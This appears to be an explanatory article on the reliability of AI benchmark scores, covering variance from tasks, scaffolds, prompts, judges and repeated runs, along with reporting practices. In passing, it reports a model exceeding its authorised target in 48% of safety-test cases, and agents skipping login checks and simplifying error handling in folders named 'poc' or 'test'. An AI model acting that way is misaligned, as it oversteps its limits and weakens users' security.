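| 1 | 126 | 1 | 126 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 14 | 1 | 126 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 126 | 0.80 |
| 9 | Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.76 |

Running seven tasks per benchmark in two scaffolds gives more reliable results than running any number of tasks in one. But this advantage is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the model-by-scaffold component runs from almost 0 to 0.37. At the low end, the second and third designs would have reliabilities of about 0.86 and 0.88, and the second scaffold would hardly matter.

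The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an even allocation of tasks would achieve similar reliability for about $19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would achieve a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. To check this, they drew 500 random subsets of the tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of subsets. Individual models still moved by four places on average. The check also overstates the reliability of small subsets, because each subset is part of the full data and shares its scaffolds and chance results.

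Adding benchmarks helps only if they distinguish between models. When the researchers removed one benchmark at a time, pooled reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, because its scores separate models unusually well. Nine benchmarks that current models nearly always pass or nearly always fail would be much less useful.

The pooled analysis also estimates each model's general ability, adjusted for the benchmarks and scaffolds it ran with. These estimates agreed with rankings from four other benchmarks better than simple averages did, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.79 instead of 0.46. However, each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and the improvement was not statistically significant on any single benchmark.

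### How far to trust these estimates

The main weakness of the HAL data is that they include few scaffolds. Eleven of the 13 appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. Most benchmarks compare HAL's generalist scaffold with one or two specialised ones. The generalist scores very low with some models, and the analysis counts these scores as model-by-scaffold variance even if faulty connections caused them. A set of well-made commercial scaffolds might therefore rank models much more consistently. For comparison, Bulut's variance shares for Terminal-Bench 2.0 imply a limit of about 0.96 for one scaffold.

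The data are also sparse in that only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark and 12 have run in only one scaffold. On several benchmarks, the 95% interval for the model variance includes zero, so the data are compatible with no general difference between the models.

Repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task are rare in HAL, so the residual mixes run-to-run chance with real differences in how well a particular model and scaffold suit a particular task. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that no statistical method can separate the two from a single attempt, because a success may reflect either a lasting strength on that task or luck, and only another attempt can help distinguish them. The HAL analysis therefore can't show how much repeated runs would improve a ranking.

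The coefficient depends on which models are compared, as does the scaffold's share of the variance. A benchmark with a low coefficient for one group of models could rank a more varied group well, so a low coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark is badly made.

The coefficients measure how reliably an evaluation ranks models. Score levels are usually less reliable, because a harsh scaffold or a hard set of tasks can lower every model's score equally without changing the ranking. Such effects matter to a company that requires a success rate of 80%. Hardy and colleagues therefore also calculate a coefficient for score levels, which counts these shared effects as error. It is lower than the ranking coefficient on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several.

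### Prompts, temperature and judges

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the same theory to choices that HAL doesn't vary: prompt wording, temperature, the judge and the number of repeated calls, or replicates. The aim is to reduce the error in an average score. For $N$ questions, $V$ prompt wordings, $J$ judges and $R$ replicates, the variance of the average has the form

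$$\frac{\sigma_N^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}+\cdots+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{N\,V\,J\,R}.$$

The dots stand for interaction terms, which also shrink as the evaluation includes more of the conditions they involve. Replicates seldom help much because the last term is usually small even with one replicate. Each additional question, wording or judge already averages out some of the randomness in individual answers.

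One experiment used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers. Three judges graded 141 responses, using five wordings of the instructions and eight replicates. Differences in how severely the judges graded accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%. Temperature and the general effect of wording were negligible. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many gradings. The full design would require 120 times as many gradings as one judge, one wording and one replicate, and would reduce the error by only a further 5%.

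These percentages apply to the level of the safety score, but the 43.8% would cancel out when comparing models scored by the same judges.

The second experiment is a direct test of how to spend a fixed budget. It used 200 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, with four prompt wordings and an answer key instead of a judge. Messing compared three ways of spending the same number of calls:

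- ask each question three times with one wording;
- ask as many questions as possible once each, with one wording;
- use a pilot of 30 questions to decide whether to add questions, wordings or replicates.

The plan based on the pilot was to add questions until all 200 had been used, and then add wordings. Asking everything three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this plan's. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. The pilot-based plan then averaged over wordings and reached about half that error at large budgets.

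The halving must apply to the error in accuracy on those 200 questions, not on MMLU questions in general. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the pilot data and prompt wording for only 2.7%, so averaging over wordings couldn't halve the error for new questions. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new questions and still has unused ones should ask those before adding more wordings.

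Messing also reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, treating the scaffold as a kind of prompt variant. The leaderboard's error bars, which reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When the intervals also account for task sampling and model-by-scaffold variation, they overlap for all 16 pairs. The model-by-scaffold standard deviation was 3.5 points, so if two models run in the same single scaffold, this variation alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about 5 points ($3.5\sqrt2$). A lead would therefore need to be about 10 points to be convincing evidence that one model is better across scaffolds in general, however many tasks the models attempted.

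Collecting more data in one setting can make an error bar more misleading. Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena comparisons, using one judge and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, these intervals contained the average over three judges and five wordings only 78% of the time, less often than with 100. This is the same problem as the single-judge limit that Anand measured.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a worked example of planning a panel of judges. Three judge models rate 120 short texts five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence of the size of these effects in real judges.

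| Wordings | Judges | Runs | Calls per text | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

A single rating has a reliability of 0.74 when other judges and wordings count as acceptable alternatives. The usual check only repeats ratings with the same judge and wording, and it gives 0.93.

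### More tasks or more runs?

For a single agent in a fixed setting, the choice is usually between new tasks and repeated runs. Suppose a new task costs $c_T$ to write and check, and each run costs $c_R$. With a fixed budget, the variance of a score for new tasks is proportional to

$$\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{m}\right)(c_T+m\,c_R),$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$ are the between-task and within-task variances. This is smallest when

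$$m=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_T}{c_R}}.$$

If new tasks take no extra effort to create, the evaluator should run each one once. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for variants of a coding task that a program can generate. With a fixed number of runs, run-to-run noise averages out equally well however the runs are divided among variants, but using more variants also averages out the differences between them.

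In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived the formula above and applied it to 16 models that attempted 99 recent programming problems five times with each of two prompts. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited runs of each problem would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The within-task variance was about 0.28 times the between-task variance, so a second run becomes as worthwhile as adding new problems only when writing a problem costs several times as much as running one.

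Repeated runs can help more when evaluating agents. For DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench, the variance between tasks was almost equal to the variance between runs of the same task. If a new task cost as much as 25 runs, the best design would run each task five times.

A few repeats of each task are worthwhile even when they hardly make the score more precise, because the evaluator needs them to estimate the within-task variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task. Using pilots of that size on half of their problems, they predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

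*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du et al., 2026) shows how to use such repeats when the claim concerns only the existing tasks. In its example, five runs are planned for each of 880 coding tasks, but the budget covers only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. The method runs every task once, then runs 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the repeats nearly always agree with the first run, the unseen runs probably would too, and the interval can be narrow. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, 15 of 16 model configurations had narrower intervals on average with this method than with 1,100 runs chosen at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

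The evaluator can also concentrate repeats on the tasks whose outcomes vary most. For a fixed set of tasks, the best number of runs for each task is proportional to the standard deviation of its results, a rule called Neyman allocation. Suppose an agent always gets the same result on 70 of 100 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 30. If the evaluator spreads 1,000 runs equally across the tasks, the score has a standard error of 0.87 points. If the evaluator already knows the results of the 70 consistent tasks and spends all 1,000 runs on the other 30, the standard error falls to 0.47 points.

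Nobody knows in advance which tasks are uncertain, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes running every task a few times first and using the results to allocate the remaining runs. Two trial runs can miss an uncertain task, because they will agree half the time even if the model has even odds of passing. The evaluator fixes the weights of the two stages beforehand, because choosing them after seeing the results could bias the score. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks graded with rubrics, found that sampling more responses for the more variable tasks consistently reduced the variance compared with equal allocation. Allocating runs this way mainly helps with claims about the existing tasks, since it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

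### When the tested conditions are not a random sample

All these projections assume that the tested conditions are like a random sample from the ones that matter, but evaluators usually use whatever scaffolds, prompts and judges they have available. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points in simple open-source scaffolds but trails by 2 points in the commercial ones that customers use. An evaluator who tests ten simple scaffolds will find a consistent lead for A and calculate a high reliability. Testing ten more simple scaffolds will make the wrong answer look more certain.

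The variance components can also change depending on which conditions count as acceptable. Messing originally tried a fifth prompt wording on MMLU that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off before giving an answer. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance without this prompt, but would have accounted for 70% if the prompt had been included and the cut-off responses marked wrong. Messing excluded it because the wordings should all ask for the same task in the same answer format. That makes sense for a test of knowledge, but a company whose customers write their own prompts might want to include careless ones, since its product has to handle them.

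Tasks raise the same problem. Zhou and colleagues used the newest 100 free problems from a programming website. These are all the free problems from a short period, not a random sample of programming problems, so they also report intervals for just those 100 problems.

The evaluator can also narrow the claim. If a company will use only two scaffolds, the evaluator can test both and treat them as fixed, so that no error comes from the choice of scaffold. The average should then weight each scaffold by how much the company uses it. In Kishore's simulated example, treating the three judges as fixed raises the reliability of the panel with four wordings and one run from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure applies only to how these three judges would rank the texts.

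Fixing a facet can also be more honest when the evaluator has only a few examples of it. In the same simulation, the estimated variance in severity between the three judges is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.14. A projection for ten new judges would depend almost entirely on where in that range the true value lies. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings to estimate the effect of prompts, and wordings are easy to write. Scaffolds take more work, so an evaluator who can test only two learns most by choosing two that differ in the ways the intended users' scaffolds do.

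## What do evaluators report today, and what should a report contain?

Evaluators now often name the scaffold and the number of runs, but many published scores still lack an interval that readers can interpret. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review led by Andrew Bean, which found that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. That figure covers research papers, not the documents that companies publish with new models.

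### What companies publish

Anthropic publishes a technical document called a "system card" with each major model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are averages over five trials at the maximum setting for effort, which controls how much the model reasons. Anthropic took scores for other developers' models from those developers' own cards and did not rerun the models.

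Some of Anthropic's recent charts have error bars labelled "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", but readers can't tell from the label whether a bar is one standard error or a confidence interval. The wording suggests that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem but kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars cover only the variation from run to run and are too short for a claim about performance on similar problems. Scale prints an unlabelled "±" after its scores. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals* found only one report with 95% intervals as error bars, METR's report on the length of tasks that models can complete.

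OpenAI's release post *GPT-6 Astra* gives its headline results as single numbers, such as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a safety test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The 0% is more reassuring if the test included many cases. By the Wilson formula, no failures in 20 independent cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%, and no failures in 300 with a rate of up to 1.3%.

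Google puts much of this information in separate methods documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) identifies which scores Google computed and which it took from public leaderboards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports pass@8 for every model on a physics benchmark, but reports an average over eight runs on the nine theory problems of a chemistry olympiad. A reader who missed the change of statistic could badly misjudge the physics result, because a model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@8 of 83%. Gemini graded the answers on both tests.

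Independent evaluators tend to disclose more. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and reports the mean plus or minus one standard error. It has trouble explaining why its scores differ from those of other evaluators, who often leave out the prompt and temperature. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* documents the tests behind a widely quoted index of model ability, including the prompts, step limits and judge models. The last column of the next table shows each test's estimated standard error for new tasks, assuming that a model scores 50% and half the variance lies between tasks.

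| Test | Tasks | Runs of each | Scaffold | Grader | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | mini-swe-agent, 500 steps | Software tests | 5.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | mini-swe-agent, 1,000 steps | Software tests | 4.9 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | None | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | Stirrup, 500 turns | Software tests and GPT-6 Luna | 3.6 |
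| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | None | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.6 |

The errors partly average out in the index. Under the same assumptions, and excluding one component that uses a different kind of score, the index has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that a model would also do better on similar tasks.

Artificial Analysis also advises against directly comparing its GDP.pdf scores with those of Surge AI, which developed the tasks. Both use the same tasks, but Artificial Analysis prepares the documents differently and uses a different judge.

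Such warnings are easily lost when someone copies scores into a new table. R&D World (2026) combined figures from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, its table lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3 as a single agent and 88.5 as a team of agents. GPT-5.5 has only one score, 84.4, which isn't labeled as either. Opus 4.8 is either level with GPT-5.5 or four points ahead, depending on which of its scores is comparable. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 84.3 to 83.4. That gap is less than one of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

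### What to include

An evaluator who follows NIST's 2026 work on statistical models would state whether a score represents benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy and give the matching interval. In 2024, Anthropic recommended reporting the mean difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' scores when comparing models. It found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. Microsoft asks for an "environment manifest" with every agent result, listing the operating system and the versions of the tools, model and scaffold.

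The following list combines these recommendations with the problems described in earlier sections.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim and the object of measurement | Reading a product's score as its model's, or a result on these tasks as one about all similar tasks |
| Task sample: version, number, how chosen, related groups | Comparing scores from different task sets, or counting related tasks as independent |
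| Runs per task and their dates | Taking a lucky run for an improvement |
| Model version, scaffold, environment, and limits on steps, time and effort | Crediting the model with an effect of the software or the budget |
| Versions and instructions of the user simulator and judge | Taking an easier customer or a more lenient judge for a better agent |
| Type and level of the interval | Reading one standard error as a 95% interval |
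| Paired difference between systems, with its own interval | Judging a lead by whether two error bars overlap |
| Failed, refused and excluded runs | Confusing a weak model with a faulty server or a strict safety filter |
| The outcome of every run on every task | Leaving other people unable to check the result or compare a new system with it |

The effort setting belongs on the list because it can change how far one model leads another. On FrontierCode Diamond, Digital Applied reports that Anthropic's model rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5 to 6%. The lead therefore grew from about 6 points to about 25. Readers could see this change in a chart of score against effort, but not in a single score.

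Microsoft's manifest includes details that few people would think to record. Many programmers' editors include a language server, a program that points out errors as code is written. With this feedback, an agent can immediately correct a mistake that it might not find until much later in a bare test container. Microsoft's testers also saw agents skip login checks and simplify error handling when the project folder had a name like "poc" (proof of concept) or "test". They recommend neutral folder names and an environment that resembles the intended users' machines. The article gives no scores for these effects, so it is unclear which details matter most.

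Recent evaluators have differed most visibly in how they handle refusals. Fable 5 has safeguards that can block a request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when this happened in the Claude Code scaffold, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Evaluators who used the model through its programming interface got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8. Some wanted to measure Fable 5 alone, and others wanted to measure what a customer would get. Both aims are reasonable, but they can produce different scores.

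The choice also affects claims about progress. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. Vellum, which compiled the scores from Anthropic's announcement, notes that Fable 5 scored zero on tasks where its safeguards intervened. Some of the gain could therefore come from fewer interventions rather than better work. To tell how much, readers would need to know how many tasks had interventions for each model.

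### One result, reported badly and well

The numbers in this example are invented. A bad report could consist of one line:

> Product A beats product B at fixing bugs, 71% to 68%.

A good one takes a paragraph:

> Products A and B, each in its own scaffold (versions attached), attempted 200 private bug-fixing tasks from 200 different programs. Each product attempted every task five times between 2 and 9 November, with limits of 500 steps and one hour. Software tests graded the results. A solved 71.0% and B solved 68.0%. A's lead, paired by task, is 3.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 5.9 for these tasks and −0.6 to 6.6 for similar tasks. Safety filters stopped 12 of A's 1,000 runs and 31 of B's, and these runs count as failures. An attached file lists the outcome of every run.

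The intervals assume that both products vary from run to run as much as DeepSWE-preview did, and that their expected scores have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. A is probably better on these 200 tasks, but the evidence that it would do better on other bugs is weaker. The lead also depends partly on the filters. If the stopped runs are excluded, A solves 71.9% and B 70.2%, so the lead falls from 3.0 points to 1.7. A customer who will be subject to the filters should use the 3.0 points, while a researcher comparing the products' ability to fix bugs may prefer the 1.7.

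### Cost, secrecy and speed

The strongest objection to all this is the price of repeated runs. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model averages $26.54 and 44 minutes per task in its index. At that price, running a 500-task benchmark five times would cost about $66,000. Few university groups could pay this for one model, and requiring five runs of every evaluation would mostly reduce the number of people who can publish them.

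However, most of the list needs no extra runs. An evaluator who has run each task once can already calculate a standard error for new tasks, pair the results with another system's, label the error bars, count the refusals and name the versions. Only the variation between runs is missing, and repeating a small number of tasks can roughly estimate it. Running 50 of the 500 tasks a second time would cost about $1,300. If the two outcomes differ on 11 of them, the within-task variance is about 0.11, give or take 0.03. That is accurate enough to show whether more runs or more tasks would help, and the better ways of allocating runs described earlier can help the evaluator get more precision from the rest of the budget.

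Anthropic also describes a way to avoid repeated runs on multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first. If the correct answer is B, the question's score is the probability the model assigns to the token "B", so one calculation replaces many sampled answers. The method doesn't work for agents or for models that reason before answering, so it can't be used for most of the expensive tests.

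Evaluators have good reason to keep test items secret, since a developer could train on them, deliberately or not, but this doesn't justify withholding results. A file showing that a system failed task 17 in two of five runs doesn't reveal what task 17 is, but anyone with the matching file for another system can use it to calculate a paired difference. Developers may also want to keep a model's weights from evaluators. Google DeepMind (2026) piloted an arrangement in which the evaluator couldn't see Gemini's weights, Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts, and cryptographic evidence supported the result.

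Private tasks still have a drawback, because outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found at least 200 broken tasks in the benchmark's public part. An evaluator with a private set could reduce the problem by publishing a few sample tasks and letting an outside reviewer audit the rest.

The last objection is that a model may be obsolete before the repeats are finished. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash with dates of 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, about three weeks apart. At 44 minutes per task, 500 tasks would take 15 days if run one after another, but evaluators can run many at once. The time pressure therefore depends partly on the evaluators' budget and on how many requests the provider accepts.

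An evaluator in a hurry can publish one run with a wide interval, mark it as provisional and add later runs as they finish. Developers already revise their documents after publication. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic added a changelog to its *System Card* (2026), which corrected the model's name on several figures and changed the effort level reported as Fable 5's best on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high".
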